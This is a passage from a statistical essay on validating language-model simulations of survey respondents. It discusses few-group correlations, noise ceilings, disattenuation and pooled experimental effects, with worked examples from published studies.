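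WMT adopted soft pairwise accuracy in 2024. Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025) used it again in *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*, with around 20 systems for each language pair, and repeated the warning that outliers can distort Pearson's r. IWSLT's *Speech Translation Metrics track* has also adopted it. WMT (2026) announced a ranking by correlation with human scores for its 2026 competition but did not name the measure in its task description.

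Researchers who simulate survey respondents could adopt soft pairwise accuracy, but they would need to watch the size of the simulated sample. They can generate as many respondents as they can pay for, and with enough of them almost any difference between two simulated averages becomes significant, so the simulated ordering of every pair would look certain. Using the same number of simulated and human respondents would limit this problem, but wouldn't remove it if the simulated answers also vary less than the human ones.

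A better measure can't make up for having too few groups, however. Four groups form only six pairs, so pairwise accuracy can take seven values, and a simulator that ranks the groups at random gets all six pairs right one time in 24. Thompson and colleagues tested their measure on sets of 12 to 15 systems.

### Why more respondents don't add groups

In all these formulas, *k* is the number of groups. The number of people doesn't appear, even when a study has recruited more than a thousand.

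If the four-strategy study had questioned a million people per strategy, sampling noise would have practically vanished, and the four human averages would have been almost exactly right. But a simulator whose equally precise averages had nothing to do with persuasion would still have had a one in ten chance of producing an r beyond ±0.9, because that chance depends on the number of strategies, not the number of respondents. Repeating the study with another million people per strategy, the same four strategies and the same simulator would give almost the same r, even if the first result was a coincidence.

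Studies of machine translation metrics also have many human ratings of each system but few systems. In 2019, human raters typically supplied 1,500 to 2,500 judgements per system where there were enough raters, but most language pairs had only 10 to 15 systems. Mathur and colleagues concluded that this was too few systems to tell, using Pearson's r, whether metrics become less reliable as translations improve.

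Dividing the same people into more groups helps less than it seems. Suppose a researcher compares averages for two sexes, four age bands, three levels of education and three party labels. That makes twelve groups, but each person belongs to four of them. Within each division, the averages weighted by group size must also add up to the same overall average, so if men are above it, women must be below it. The twelve averages therefore contain only eight free differences, compared with eleven for twelve separate groups, so the threshold of 0.576 is too low here.

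Doudkin and colleagues could have correlated averages across their twelve combinations of strategy and form of persuasion, which had no people in common. Each average would have been noisier, because it would have come from about 94 people instead of 280. The correlation would also have measured something different, because it would have partly depended on whether agents respond to a chatbot and a fixed text the way people do.

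### When the groups are the only ones of interest

Most of this can be answered when the groups compared are the only ones of interest. A city that has written four messages and will never write a fifth doesn't need to generalize to other messages. For that city, r describes how well the simulation matched people on those four, just as a family's average height describes that family. Fisher's interval treats the groups as a sample, so it wouldn't measure the uncertainty relevant to the city. The only uncertainty left comes from questioning some residents rather than all of them, and more respondents reduce it. The city could estimate it by repeatedly redrawing respondents at random within each group and recalculating r.

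Statisticians call groups like these fixed, and groups that stand for a larger set random. The reply is correct for fixed groups, but a validation that applies only to them loses most of its purpose. The city already has human results for all four messages, so it no longer needs the simulation to choose between them. A researcher who cites r as grounds for simulating responses to a fifth message treats the first four as a sample. Doudkin and colleagues likewise wanted to learn about testing interventions in general, not only their four.

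Psychologists had this argument long before language models. In 1973 Herbert Clark criticised language studies that tested people on a short list of words and then generalised to all words of that kind. The studies' statistics accounted for the choice of participants but not of words, so a result could depend on a few unusual words and still look significant. He called this the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy. Jacob Westfall, Charles Judd and David Kenny later showed that when people in an experiment respond to a small set of pictures or texts, adding participants raises the chance of detecting a real effect only up to a limit.

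Treating four messages as a random sample is optimistic, because researchers rarely choose messages at random. *Mind Which Bird You Favour* (Shayegh and Kazemi, 2026) discusses the equivalent problem in machine translation, where the systems compared are "a small, filtered sample" of those that exist. Metrics that detect errors of meaning will come out best if those systems differ mainly in how accurately they convey the meaning, but other metrics will if the systems differ mainly in how natural they sound. Similarly, a simulator that responds to a message's emotional tone but not to its facts could do well on four messages that differ mainly in tone and badly on four that differ mainly in facts.

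Shayegh and Kazemi give the systems unequal weights so that meaning and naturalness contribute in a chosen proportion. They don't try to make the sample representative, because nobody knows what the full range of systems looks like. They keep the weights as close to equal as they can, because uneven weights reduce the effective number of systems, which is 1 divided by the sum of the squared weights. With four groups weighted 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1, the effective number is 2.9. This kind of reduction is a small problem with 15 systems but hardly acceptable with four.

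The reply is strongest for demographic groups, since a country's regions or age bands are a complete set. A pollster who finds that simulated and human averages agree across all twelve regions isn't generalising to a thirteenth. But the pollster will want to use the simulation for a new question, and that means generalising from a sample of one question, however many regions it was tested in.

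## Sampling noise in the human averages

In most validation studies, even a perfect simulator couldn't be expected to reach a correlation of 1, because the human averages are estimates. Researchers question a few hundred people per group, and a different few hundred would give slightly different averages. This sampling noise hardly matters when the groups differ a lot, but when they differ as little as the four persuasion strategies did, it may account for most of the variation between the human averages, and no simulator can predict it.

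### Reliability and the ceiling it sets

Reliability is the share of the variance between observed group averages that comes from real differences between the groups. Let τ be the standard deviation of the true averages, the ones researchers would find if they could question everybody. Let σ be the standard deviation of individual answers within a group, and *n* the number of people per group. Sampling noise adds a variance of σ²/*n*, so the reliability of the human averages is

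$$R_h=\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2/n}$$

A reliability of 1 means that the averages contain no noise, and 0 means that the groups differ only by chance.

To see what noise does to a correlation, write each human average as a true value plus an error, *h* = *t* + *e*, and each simulated average as *s* = *u* + *d*, where *u* is the average of infinitely many simulated answers. If the errors are unrelated to each other and to the true values, they cancel out on average in the top of the formula for r, which depends on how *h* and *s* vary together. But they increase the variances in the bottom. The observed correlation is therefore smaller than the true one, and for a large number of groups it is

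$$r_{\text{observed}}=r_{\text{true}}\times\sqrt{R_h\,R_s}$$

where *R_s* is the reliability of the simulated averages. Statisticians call this shrinkage attenuation. A perfect simulator has a true correlation of 1, and with enough simulated respondents *R_s* is close to 1 too. What remains is √*R_h*, the noise ceiling.

The assumption about errors can fail when digital twins are in the same groups as the people they copy. The simulated averages then reproduce some of the human sampling error, and r can exceed the ceiling.

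### A ceiling of 0.45

Each strategy in the experiment by Doudkin and colleagues had about 282 human participants. Suppose that changes in an outcome have a standard deviation of 0.10 within each group, on a scale with a maximum of 1, and that the true effects of the four strategies have a standard deviation of 0.003. The second figure is plausible because people's intentions changed by an average of only 0.007.

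The noise variance is 0.10² / 282, or about 0.0000355, and the true variance is 0.003², or 0.000009. Reliability is therefore 0.000009 / 0.0000445, or about 0.20, so about four fifths of the variance between the human averages would be noise. The ceiling on the correlation is √0.20, or about 0.45.

With only four groups, r also varies widely around that value. If the effects and errors follow normal distributions, a perfect simulator has a 22% chance of a negative correlation and a 15% chance of one above 0.9. For a simulator unrelated to the human results, the chances are 50% and 5%. A low or negative r may therefore not indicate a flaw in the simulator, and a high r is only weak evidence that it works, since a perfect simulator is only three times as likely as an unrelated one to get above 0.9.

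More respondents reduce the sampling noise in the human averages, even though they don't add groups. But raising the reliability of those averages from 0.20 to 0.80 would have required about 4,400 people per strategy.

### How researchers estimate a ceiling

The simplest way to estimate reliability is to calculate the noise variance from the spread of answers within each group, then subtract it from the observed variance between the group averages. The remainder estimates the true variance.

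Researchers can also split each group's respondents at random into two halves, average each half, and correlate the two sets of averages. Each half has only half the respondents, so this correlation understates the reliability of the full sample. The Spearman-Brown formula corrects for that:

$$R_h=\frac{2\,r_{\text{halves}}}{1+r_{\text{halves}}}$$

If the halves correlate at 0.68, the full sample has a reliability of 0.81 and a ceiling of 0.90.

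In *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026) asked four models to estimate how acceptable people in each of 90 societies find 150 everyday scenarios, such as arguing at a party. They compared the estimates with survey averages from 25,422 people. The ceiling, calculated from split halves, averaged 0.90 over the scenarios, even though half of the survey averages came from 54 people or fewer. The societies differed enough for small samples to detect the differences, whereas 282 people per group may be far too few to distinguish four similar messages.

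Within each scenario, the models' estimates correlated with the survey across societies at only 0.23 to 0.33 on average. Noise in the human data would still allow a correlation of up to 0.90, so it can't be the main reason the correlations were so low.

Comparing two halves of a sample doesn't reveal errors that both halves share. About 70% of the respondents in the average society were students, so a model's estimates might differ from the survey averages even if they were correct for the whole population. Eriksson and colleagues tested for this by asking one model, GPT-5, about students specifically, and its correlations barely improved.

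A retest questions the same people again, usually after a few weeks. It shows how much individuals' answers fluctuate, but not how much the group averages would change with different participants. If one group happened to get more enthusiastic participants, it will probably score high both times. A retest can therefore make group averages look like more reliable estimates for a wider population than they are.

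A second human sample, recruited separately, avoids that problem but costs as much as the first. It also lets researchers check whether the simulation predicts the first sample as well as the second sample does. A perfect simulator should do better than the second sample, which has its own noise. If both samples have a reliability of 0.64, they correlate with each other at about 0.64, while the ceiling for a noise-free simulator is 0.80.

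*How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions* (2026) similarly distinguishes two benchmarks for ratings of texts. The first represents human-level performance and is the correlation between a typical rater and the average of the others. The second is stricter and is the correlation that an ideal model would reach. The paper notes that real models may occasionally exceed either benchmark through sampling noise.

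### Correcting the correlation for noise

Researchers can also turn the attenuation formula around to estimate what the correlation would be without noise:

$$r_{\text{corrected}}=\frac{r_{\text{observed}}}{\sqrt{R_h\,R_s}}$$

Correcting a correlation for noise in the measurements is called disattenuation. When Eriksson and colleagues applied it to both the survey averages and the models' estimates, the range of average correlations rose from 0.23–0.33 to 0.26–0.40, but the models still did poorly.

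The correction works well there because reliability is high and there are about 90 societies for each scenario. When reliability is low, small errors in estimating it change the corrected correlation a lot. Suppose the observed correlation is 0.30 and the simulated averages are free of noise. An estimated reliability of 0.40 gives a corrected correlation of 0.47, while 0.20 gives 0.67 and 0.10 gives 0.95. With a reliability of 0.20, any observed correlation above 0.45 gives a corrected one above 1, which is impossible for a true correlation. This can happen even when the calculation is right, because the observed correlation can exceed its expected value by chance.

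Having few groups makes this worse because reliability is harder to estimate. With the four strategies in the example, the observed variance would be smaller than the noise variance about half the time, making the estimated true variance negative. Using split halves would do little better, because their averages would correlate negatively 43% of the time, and the formula would then require the square root of a negative number.

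Researchers handle impossible values in different ways. *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of correlations between personality scales, caps corrected correlations at ±1 and warns that underestimated reliabilities inflate them. Eriksson and colleagues excluded scenarios where a model's reliability wasn't positive, at most three of the 150 for any model. Either solution is acceptable when it affects a few values out of many, but a study with a single correlation over four groups has no other correlations to rely on.

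Disattenuation also adds no evidence that the simulator works. It divides r and both ends of its confidence interval by the same number, so an interval that included zero before the correction still does. With hundreds of experimental effects, researchers can estimate both reliability and r much more precisely.

### A simulated panel with 90% of human reliability

*LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings* (Maier, Rismal and colleagues, 2025) uses a noise benchmark to support a well-known claim about simulated consumers. The human data come from 57 surveys about ideas for personal-care products, with 9,300 respondents in total. In each survey, 150 to 400 Americans saw one product idea and rated how likely they were to buy it, from 1 to 5.

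The human averages were all close to 4, and the paper gives their standard deviation as 0.1 in one place and 0.2 in another. To find out how much of this small variation was real, Maier and colleagues split each survey's respondents into two halves 2,000 times and correlated the halves' averages across the 57 products. Their measure, correlation attainment, is the average correlation between simulated and human panels of that size divided by the average correlation between the human halves.

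The researchers prompted GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash with respondents' demographic details and an image of the product idea. When they asked for a number, GPT-4o nearly always answered 3. They got more realistic answers by having the model describe its reaction in a sentence or two. A second program compared the text with five reference statements, one for each point on the scale, and converted the similarities into probabilities for the five ratings. They wrote six sets of reference statements and usually averaged the results.

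The table compares several versions. Distribution similarity is based on the shares of human and simulated answers at or below each point on the scale. It equals 1 minus the largest gap between the two shares at any point, so 1 is a perfect match.

| Model | Persona | Form of answer | Distribution similarity | r over 57 products | Attainment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Demographic | Number | 0.26 | 0.66 | 82% |
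| GPT-4o | Demographic | Text, six sets averaged | 0.88 | 0.72 | 90% |
| Gemini | Demographic | Text, six sets averaged | 0.80 | 0.72 | 91% |
| Gemini | None | Text, best set | 0.91 | 0.41 | 50% |
| Gemini | None | Text, six sets averaged | 0.91 | 0.14 | 16% |

The panel without personas produced the most realistic-looking ratings but the worst ranking of the products. Its ratings were mostly 4s and 5s, like the human ones, and its overall average was about right, but it gave nearly every product the same ratings. Since people also gave the products similar ratings, a simulation can match each distribution well without distinguishing good products from bad ones. GPT-4o's numerical answers had an unrealistic distribution but ranked the products fairly well.

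GPT-4o's 90% attainment is relative to the correlation between the human halves, which Maier and colleagues describe as the theoretical maximum. However, a noise-free simulator could beat that correlation, because it only measures how well a second human panel would do. They don't report the correlation, but the other figures imply that it was about 0.80 or lower, so a perfect simulator could have reached an attainment of at least 112%. If the simulated averages contained little noise, GPT-4o's 90% corresponds to a correlation of at most about 0.81 with the true human averages. That is still a good result over 57 products, and the comparison with a second panel is useful to a company deciding whether to pay for one.

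A stronger reason for caution is that the researchers adjusted the reference statements by hand for these same 57 surveys. They acknowledge that the statements may work less well elsewhere. In one further experiment, they wrote new statements for a question about the product's relevance and attainment was 82%, but the products and respondents were the same.

The authors also have a commercial interest. Seven of the nine work for PyMC Labs, a data-science consultancy, and the other two for Colgate-Palmolive, which sells personal-care products. *Can AI predict what customers will buy?* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the surveys measured what people said they might buy, not what they bought. It also describes a later study by the Nuremberg Institute for Market Decisions, in which the same rating method made the distribution of answers more realistic, but the simulated consumers were still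 too positive about brands and too similar to each other.

### Accuracy relative to people's own consistency

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) used a retest as their benchmark in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, the first version of their interview study. GPT-4o simulations based on the interview transcripts matched participants' answers to 68.85% of questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey. Participants repeated 81.25% of their own answers when they retook the survey two weeks later. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the study's headline result, a normalised accuracy of 0.85.

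Simulations given only demographic details scored 0.71, and random guessing would score over 0.4, so a score of 0.85 doesn't mean that the interviews provided 85% of what there was to know about a person. The score can also exceed 1. Suppose someone answers "agree" 80% of the time and "disagree" 20% of the time, at random. That person will repeat an earlier answer 68% of the time, but a model that always answers "agree" will be right 80% of the time, so its normalised accuracy will be 0.80/0.68, or 1.18.

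Later results are higher. In the revised version of the study, which uses Claude Opus 5.5, Park and colleagues report 0.88 with interviews and 0.92 with both interviews and survey answers. Hullman and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Toubia and colleagues, whose digital twins reached 88% of people's own consistency in behavioural economics experiments.

Normalisation was much less stable for correlations. For each person, Park and colleagues correlated five simulated personality scores with the five real ones, then divided the result by the correlation between the person's own two sets of scores. With only five points, this second correlation is close to zero for some people, and dividing by it gives very large values. In the first version of the paper, the normalised correlations for five economic games averaged 0.66 but had a standard deviation of 2.83.

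In the revised version, the result depends heavily on the method of correction. Simulations with both interviews and survey answers had an average correlation of 0.86 with people's personality scores, and people's retest correlation was 0.95. Averaging the individual ratios gives a seemingly perfect 1.00, while applying the disattenuation formula to the averages gives a much more believable 0.88.

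Park and colleagues also compared the effects of five experiments. In the first version of the paper, simulated and human effects correlated at 0.98, and human effects in the two waves correlated at 0.99, which gives a normalised correlation of 0.99. Participants were in the same conditions both times, so the retest correlation doesn't reflect noise from random assignment. The 0.98 depended heavily on one experiment with a human effect of 9.45; none of the others exceeded 0.90, and without that experiment the correlation is 0.75. The revised version gives that effect as 0.41 and the correlation for interview-based simulations as 0.91, with a 95% interval from 0.14 to 0.99.

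### Noise in the simulated averages

Simulated averages contain sampling noise too, but researchers can reduce it cheaply by generating more answers. Eriksson and colleagues queried each model five times per scenario and society, and the averages' reliability ranged from 0.59 for GPT-5.4 to 0.94 for Claude Opus 4.6. Although Claude's averages were the most reliable, their average correlation with the survey was 0.23, the lowest of the four models.

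Whether to correct for noise in the model's averages depends on how they will be used. The corrected correlation estimates how well the model would do with unlimited queries. Someone who plans to average five queries will still have that noise, so they should correct only for noise in the human data.

More queries can't remove the variation between prompts. Two reasonable wordings of the same instructions can give different group averages, and repeating one of them a million times only measures that wording's averages more precisely. If σ_s is the standard deviation of answers to the same prompt and ω is the standard deviation of the shifts that rewording causes in a group's average, then the error variance with *P* prompts and *m* answers per prompt is

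$$\frac{\omega^2}{P}+\frac{\sigma_s^2}{P\,m}$$

Suppose σ_s is 1 point and ω is 0.1. With one prompt and 100 answers per group, the typical error is 0.14 points. Raising the number of answers to 10,000 lowers it only to 0.10. Dividing the same 10,000 answers among ten prompts lowers it to 0.03.

In the study of social norms, GPT-5's estimates when the prompt said "people" correlated at only 0.73 across societies with its estimates when the prompt said "university students", whereas the human averages for all respondents and for students correlated at 0.98. Maier and colleagues found that changing the temperature usually made little difference, but describing the product in text instead of showing an image lowered Gemini's attainment from 91% to 73%, a drop that repeated runs of the image version would not have revealed.

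## Correlations pooled over hundreds of experimental effects

Pooling effects from many experiments gives researchers far more data points, and the best evidence for simulated respondents comes from a study that did this. In *Large Language Models Can Predict the Results of Social Science Experiments* (*Nature*, July 2026), Ashwini Ashokkumar, Luke Hewitt, Isaias Ghezae and Robb Willer used GPT-4 to predict the results of 70 American survey experiments, with 469 effects and 119,330 participants. The predicted effects correlated strongly with the real ones. The article also covers a second archive of 606 effects from 15 megastudies, which are large experiments that each test many treatments at once.

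The same four researchers released an earlier working paper, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues), in August 2024. It used a slightly different version of the archive, with 476 effects and 105,165 participants, and many of the most widely quoted figures come from it.

### Predicting 70 experiments with GPT-4

The original researchers had preregistered all 70 experiments, recording their plans before collecting data, and had surveyed nationally representative samples. For each experiment, Ashokkumar and colleagues gave GPT-4 a persona, the text that participants in one condition had seen, and the question those participants had answered. Together, the personas represented a cross-section of Americans. Ashokkumar's team averaged the results over differently worded prompts.

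Many survey experiments compare several versions of a text, none of which is an obvious control. The researchers therefore randomly picked one condition in each experiment as the control, calculated the other conditions' effects relative to it, and correlated the predicted and real effects across all the experiments. They did this 16 times with new random picks and reported the median r.

In the working paper, the median correlation was 0.85, or 0.91 after correcting for sampling noise. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?*, reanalysed the data released with the *Nature* article. They found a correlation of 0.81 across the 156 comparisons for which the original researchers had stated a hypothesis. These comparisons came from 51 of the experiments.

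Memory can't explain the result, although GPT-4's training data may have included reports of some of these experiments. The working paper reports a correlation of 0.90 for studies that were still unpublished when the training data ended, and the *Nature* article also reports high correlations for such studies. The effects in the unpublished studies may have varied more, which raises r, so the 0.90 doesn't show that GPT-4 predicts unfamiliar experiments better than familiar ones.

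### Human forecasters as a benchmark

The researchers also asked people to predict the results of these experiments, because a correlation of 0.85 would be less impressive if anybody could guess them. In the working paper, forecasts by members of the public correlated at 0.79 with the real effects. The *Nature* article concludes that GPT-4 was about as accurate as pooled human forecasts, and that in the megastudies it was comparable to pooled forecasts by experts. Hullman and colleagues cite a review of 53 studies, of which only this team's compared a model's predictions with human predictions on new scenarios.

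The human forecasts were pooled, which matters. In *Can large language models help predict results*, Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024) compared individual and averaged forecasts of 24 then-unpublished effects from an experiment on how people judge men and women who get angry at work. The university participants in the last row made these forecasts before they could consult a chatbot.

| Forecasters | Average r of a single forecast | r of the averaged forecast | Average squared error of the averaged forecast |
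|---|---|---|---|
| 119 researchers | 0.61 | 0.87 | 0.02 |
| GPT-4, 50 runs | 0.75 | 0.89 | 0.03 |
| GPT-3.5, 43 runs | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| University participants | 0.43 | 0.92 | 0.13 |

A single run of GPT-4 beat the typical researcher, but the averages of the two were about equally good. Averaging helps most when forecasters make different mistakes. If each of *m* forecasts has a correlation of r₁ with the results and the forecasts correlate with each other at ρ, the correlation of their average is roughly

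$$r_{\text{average}}=r_1\sqrt{\frac{m}{1+(m-1)\rho}}$$

The figures in the table imply that forecasts from two researchers correlated at about 0.5 and forecasts from two runs of GPT-4 at about 0.7, so running the same model again adds less than asking another researcher.

The formula also explains why combining GPT-4's predictions with human forecasts was more accurate than using either alone, a finding that the economist Steve Bickley emphasised in a commentary on the *Nature* article. If the predictions and forecasts each have a correlation of 0.80 with the results and 0.70 with each other, their average has a correlation of 0.87 with the results.

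The university participants had the highest averaged correlation, but their squared error was more than six times that of the researchers. They could tell which effects would be larger, but not how large they would be.

The 24 effects are also less varied than 24 unrelated effects would be. Participants in the original experiment rated angry and calm people on six traits, such as competence and warmth, and there is one effect per trait for each combination of the rated person's gender and the participant's gender. Gender mattered little, and Lippert and colleagues note that the high correlations mostly reflect differences between the traits. The 95% interval for GPT-4's correlation of 0.89 is 0.76 to 0.95 if the 24 effects are separate, but about 0.28 to 0.99 if there are effectively only six.

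### How r depends on what is pooled

The working paper reports much lower correlations for some sets of effects than for others.

| Effects | r |
|---|---|
| All experiments in the main archive | 0.85 |
| Experiments unpublished when the training data ended | 0.90 |
| Treatments within survey megastudies | 0.47 |
| Treatments within field megastudies | 0.27 |
| Differences in effect by gender | −0.01 |
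| Differences in effect by ethnicity | 0.16 |
| Differences in effect by party | −0.03 |

The pooled correlation of 0.85 is raised by the variety of the experiments. Some changed people's answers a lot and others hardly at all, whereas treatments in a megastudy usually have the same aim and similar effects. Suppose GPT-4's predictions are typically off by 4 points in both cases. If the true effects have a standard deviation of 8 points, the correlation is 0.89. If they have a standard deviation of 2 points, it is 0.45, although the predictions are just as accurate. The low correlations for megastudies therefore don't prove that GPT-4 predicted the effects of those treatments less accurately.

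Pooling can also hide an inability to rank treatments. A pooled correlation has two parts, one from differences between experiments and one from differences within them:

$$r_{\text{pooled}}=r_{\text{between}}\sqrt{B_hB_s}+r_{\text{within}}\sqrt{(1-B_h)(1-B_s)}$$

Here *B_h* is the share of the variance in human effects that lies between experiments, and *B_s* is the same share for simulated effects. The between-experiment correlation compares the experiments' average effects, and the within-experiment correlation compares the effects' deviations from those averages. If both shares are 80%, a simulator with a correlation of 0.95 between experiments and 0.30 within them has a pooled correlation of 0.82.

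In an extreme example from education research, *What Do Digital Traces Predict?* (2026) tested whether models could predict ratings of students' online research from data such as the content of the web pages they consulted. In one analysis, the correlation was 0.415 with several tasks pooled but 0.015 within tasks. The model distinguished between tasks but could predict almost nothing about which students did better on the same task.

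A city choosing among messages about a charge on disposable cups is in the same position as the organisers of a megastudy. It already knows the topic, the outcome and the population, so it gains nothing from a model's ability to predict that a message about cups will have a smaller effect than a message about something else. The within-study correlation of 0.47 is therefore a better guide for the city than the pooled correlation of 0.85.

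Field megastudies measure what people do outside a survey, which may be harder to predict than what they say. Li and Ji (2026) found a similar pattern in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, which used three small models to simulate an experiment with 11 climate interventions in 62 countries. The models' predicted effects were further off for an environmental action than for belief in climate change or support for climate policy.

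The last three rows of the table concern interactions, which are differences between treatment effects in two groups, such as the effect among women minus the effect among men. GPT-4 had almost no success predicting them. This is compatible with Bickley's report that the model did broadly well across demographic groups, though it was somewhat more accurate for white and Republican samples. A model can predict that a message will raise support by 5 points among both women and men, and be nearly right about each group, without predicting which group will respond more.

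These correlations are weak evidence against GPT-4, however, because interactions are hard to measure. With equal numbers of men and women, the sampling error of the difference between their effects is twice that of the effect in the whole sample. If the true interactions are also small, even perfect predictions of them would correlate weakly with the measured ones. But a campaign has no reason to trust the simulation when choosing different messages for different groups.

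### How many data points there are

The 469 effects are not independent, because effects from the same experiment involve the same topic and often the same control group. If the people in the control group happen to give unusually low answers, every treatment in that experiment looks more effective than it is. With groups of equal size, the sampling errors of two effects that share a control correlate at 0.5. Similarly, if GPT-4 mispredicts how people in the control condition will answer, all its predicted effects for that experiment are off by the same amount.

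If experiments contribute *m* effects each, and two effects from the same experiment correlate at ρ_h among humans and at ρ_s in the simulation, the equivalent number of independent effects for testing whether r differs from zero is roughly

$$k_{\text{effective}}=\frac{k}{1+(m-1)\,\rho_h\,\rho_s}$$

The archive has an average of 6.7 effects per experiment. With both correlations at 0.5, its 469 effects are worth about 190 independent ones.

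The main result still clearly holds after this correction. Treating all 476 effects in the working paper as independent gives a 95% interval between 0.82 and 0.87 for the correlation of 0.85. Counting each of the 70 experiments as a single data point, which is very cautious, only widens the interval to between 0.77 and 0.90.

Researchers can also inflate the number of data points by comparing every condition with every other. Shao and colleagues count 1,678 such pairs in the archive. An experiment with five conditions has ten pairs, but six of those differences can be calculated from the four between one condition and the rest. The extra pairs add no new information and give experiments with many conditions more weight. To avoid overstating their certainty, Shao and colleagues calculate intervals by repeatedly redrawing whole experiments, which keeps each experiment's effects together.

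### When any condition can be the control

Choosing a control at random also affects r. If an experiment compares two versions of a text and the first raises support by 5 points relative to the second, the effect is +5 when the second is the control and −5 when the first is. Swapping the control reverses the sign of both the human effect and the predicted one. This can change the correlation a lot even though the data are the same, as in this invented example with four experiments.

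| Experiment | Human effect | Predicted effect | Human effect after swapping B and D | Predicted effect after swapping B and D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 10 | 4 | 10 |
| B | 5 | 8 | −5 | −8 |
| C | 5 | 12 | 5 | 12 |
| D | 6 | 10 | −6 | −10 |
| r | 0.00 | | 1.00 | |

In the first version, all the effects are positive, and the correlation of 0 shows that the predictions don't indicate which are larger. After the swap, the correlation is perfect because the predictions have the same signs as the human effects. Swapping any other two controls gives a correlation of at least 0.98.

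When controls are chosen at random, predicting the direction of each effect correctly therefore raises a model's r a lot. This is reasonable when an experiment has no natural control, since getting the direction right is then a real achievement. But predicting the direction is different from predicting which of several successful treatments works best. The 16 repetitions ensure that the headline figure doesn't depend on one lucky choice of controls, but they reuse the same experiments, so they add no evidence about whether GPT-4 would do well on others.

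Researchers who want a figure that doesn't depend on these signs can leave out the step in which Pearson's formula subtracts the averages:

$$\frac{\sum h_i s_i}{\sqrt{\sum h_i^2\,\sum s_i^2}}$$

Swapping the control in a two-condition experiment changes the sign of both *h* and *s*, so their product and their squares don't change. In the example, the result is 0.98 before and after the swap. In experiments with more than two conditions, the choice of control still matters because it determines which differences go into the calculation.

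### Ranking anti-vaccination posts

To examine a possible misuse, Ashokkumar and colleagues also tested whether GPT-4 could identify which social media posts would most reduce people's intentions to get vaccinated against COVID-19. Bickley points out that a model that refuses to write such posts could still help someone pick the most harmful ones from an existing set.

In the working paper, the predicted and measured effects of the posts correlated at 0.49, or 0.96 after disattenuation. If the simulated averages contained little noise, this implies a reliability of about 0.26 for the human effects, so roughly three quarters of the variance between them was sampling noise.

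The corrected correlation is more relevant, because someone trying to do harm cares about a post's real effect, not a noisy measurement of it. But 0.96 is very uncertain. If the reliability were 0.20 instead of 0.26, the corrected correlation would be 1.10. The uncorrected correlation is uncertain too. If there were 50 posts, for example, its 95% interval would run from 0.25 to 0.68, and dividing both ends by the same correction gives 0.48 to 1.32. The result is good evidence that GPT-4 can help find harmful posts, but not that it can rank them almost perfectly.

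The 0.49 for these posts is almost the same as the 0.47 for treatments in survey megastudies, so noise in the human data may account for much of that low figure too.

### Predictions that are too large

GPT-4 systematically overestimated the effects, by a factor of about two according to Bickley. In the working paper, the calibration slope was 0.56, so a predicted effect of 9 points corresponded to a real one of about 5. Multiplying the predictions by 0.56 reduced the RMSE from 10.9 to 5.3 points but left r unchanged.

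Shao and colleagues found that rescaling helped even more when they compared GPT-4 with a forecaster who always predicts no effect. Over the 156 hypothesised comparisons, GPT-4's mean squared error was only 10% lower than the forecaster's before rescaling, but 66% lower after it. They calculated each experiment's scaling factor from the other experiments, so the improvement doesn't come from fitting the factor to the results being predicted.

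Someone simulating a new experiment could use the same rescaling factor if the experiment resembles those in the archive, but a correlation of 0.81 doesn't show that it does. Without rescaling, a model with such a correlation was barely more accurate than assuming that no treatment had any effect.

### Using the predictions for pilot studies

Ashokkumar and colleagues argue that models can help researchers pilot studies, choose which interventions to test and identify published effects that need replication, but they don't propose replacing human participants. They surveyed 460 social scientists about likely uses and risks, and tried several of the uses on their archives.

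Even the lower correlations could be useful for choosing interventions. Suppose a researcher has ten messages whose true effects follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2 points, and picks the one with the highest predicted effect. On average, how much better that message is than one picked at random depends on the correlation between the predicted and true effects:

| Correlation with the true effects | Average gain over a random pick |
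|---|---|
| 0.27 | 0.8 points |
| 0.47 | 1.4 points |
| 0.85 | 2.6 points |
| 1.00 | 3.1 points |

With a correlation of 0.47, a few thousand queries give the researcher almost half of the possible gain. The real gain could be larger, because noise in the human data probably lowered the megastudy correlations.

Hullman and colleagues are more sceptical about piloting. They point out that when researchers look for new effects, usually few of their many ideas work, and those that do tend to have small effects. If 10 out of 100 ideas work, and a simulation flags 8 of those 10 but also 27 of the other 90, fewer than a quarter of the flagged ideas would be real. That is still more than twice the success rate of choosing at random, so the simulation would save money, but only if the researcher then tests the flagged ideas on people. The assumed false alarm rate of 30% isn't high, given that simulations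 in another large archive produced significant effects for up to 83% of the results that weren't significant among humans.

Predictions of direction are also least reliable for small effects. Hullman and colleagues cite a study of simulated social interactions, such as bargaining over a mug, in which a model correctly predicted the direction of 10 of 12 effects. Both mistakes were on smaller effects.

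Choosing a prompt is also difficult when a researcher has human answers only from a control group. Li and Ji imitated this situation and chose the prompt that best predicted those answers. This prompt predicted treatment effects less accurately than the basic prompt for eight of the nine combinations of model and outcome. Even with the basic prompt, the models' predicted effects were off by 8.7 to 9.4 points on average, about twice the error of two simple regression models. Li and Ji tested GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3 Haiku, which were inexpensive even when new, so current models may do better.

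Recht remains doubtful about simulated respondents but calls language models excellent at prediction. He cites October 2026 work by the economist Eva Vivalt in which models predicted the outcomes of randomised trials published that year with surprising accuracy. He thinks the remaining academic disputes are about measurement and interpretation.

A good record on past experiments may not carry over to a new one. In *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) slightly reworded 30 moral scenarios from earlier research and collected new ratings. The changes significantly reduced the similarity between human and model ratings, though by different amounts for different models. Schröder and colleagues advise researchers to compare simulated and human answers for their own experiment. A researcher with ten messages could test a few on people before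 relying on the simulation for the others, although a correlation over so few messages would provide very little information.

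## Matching group averages without matching individual people

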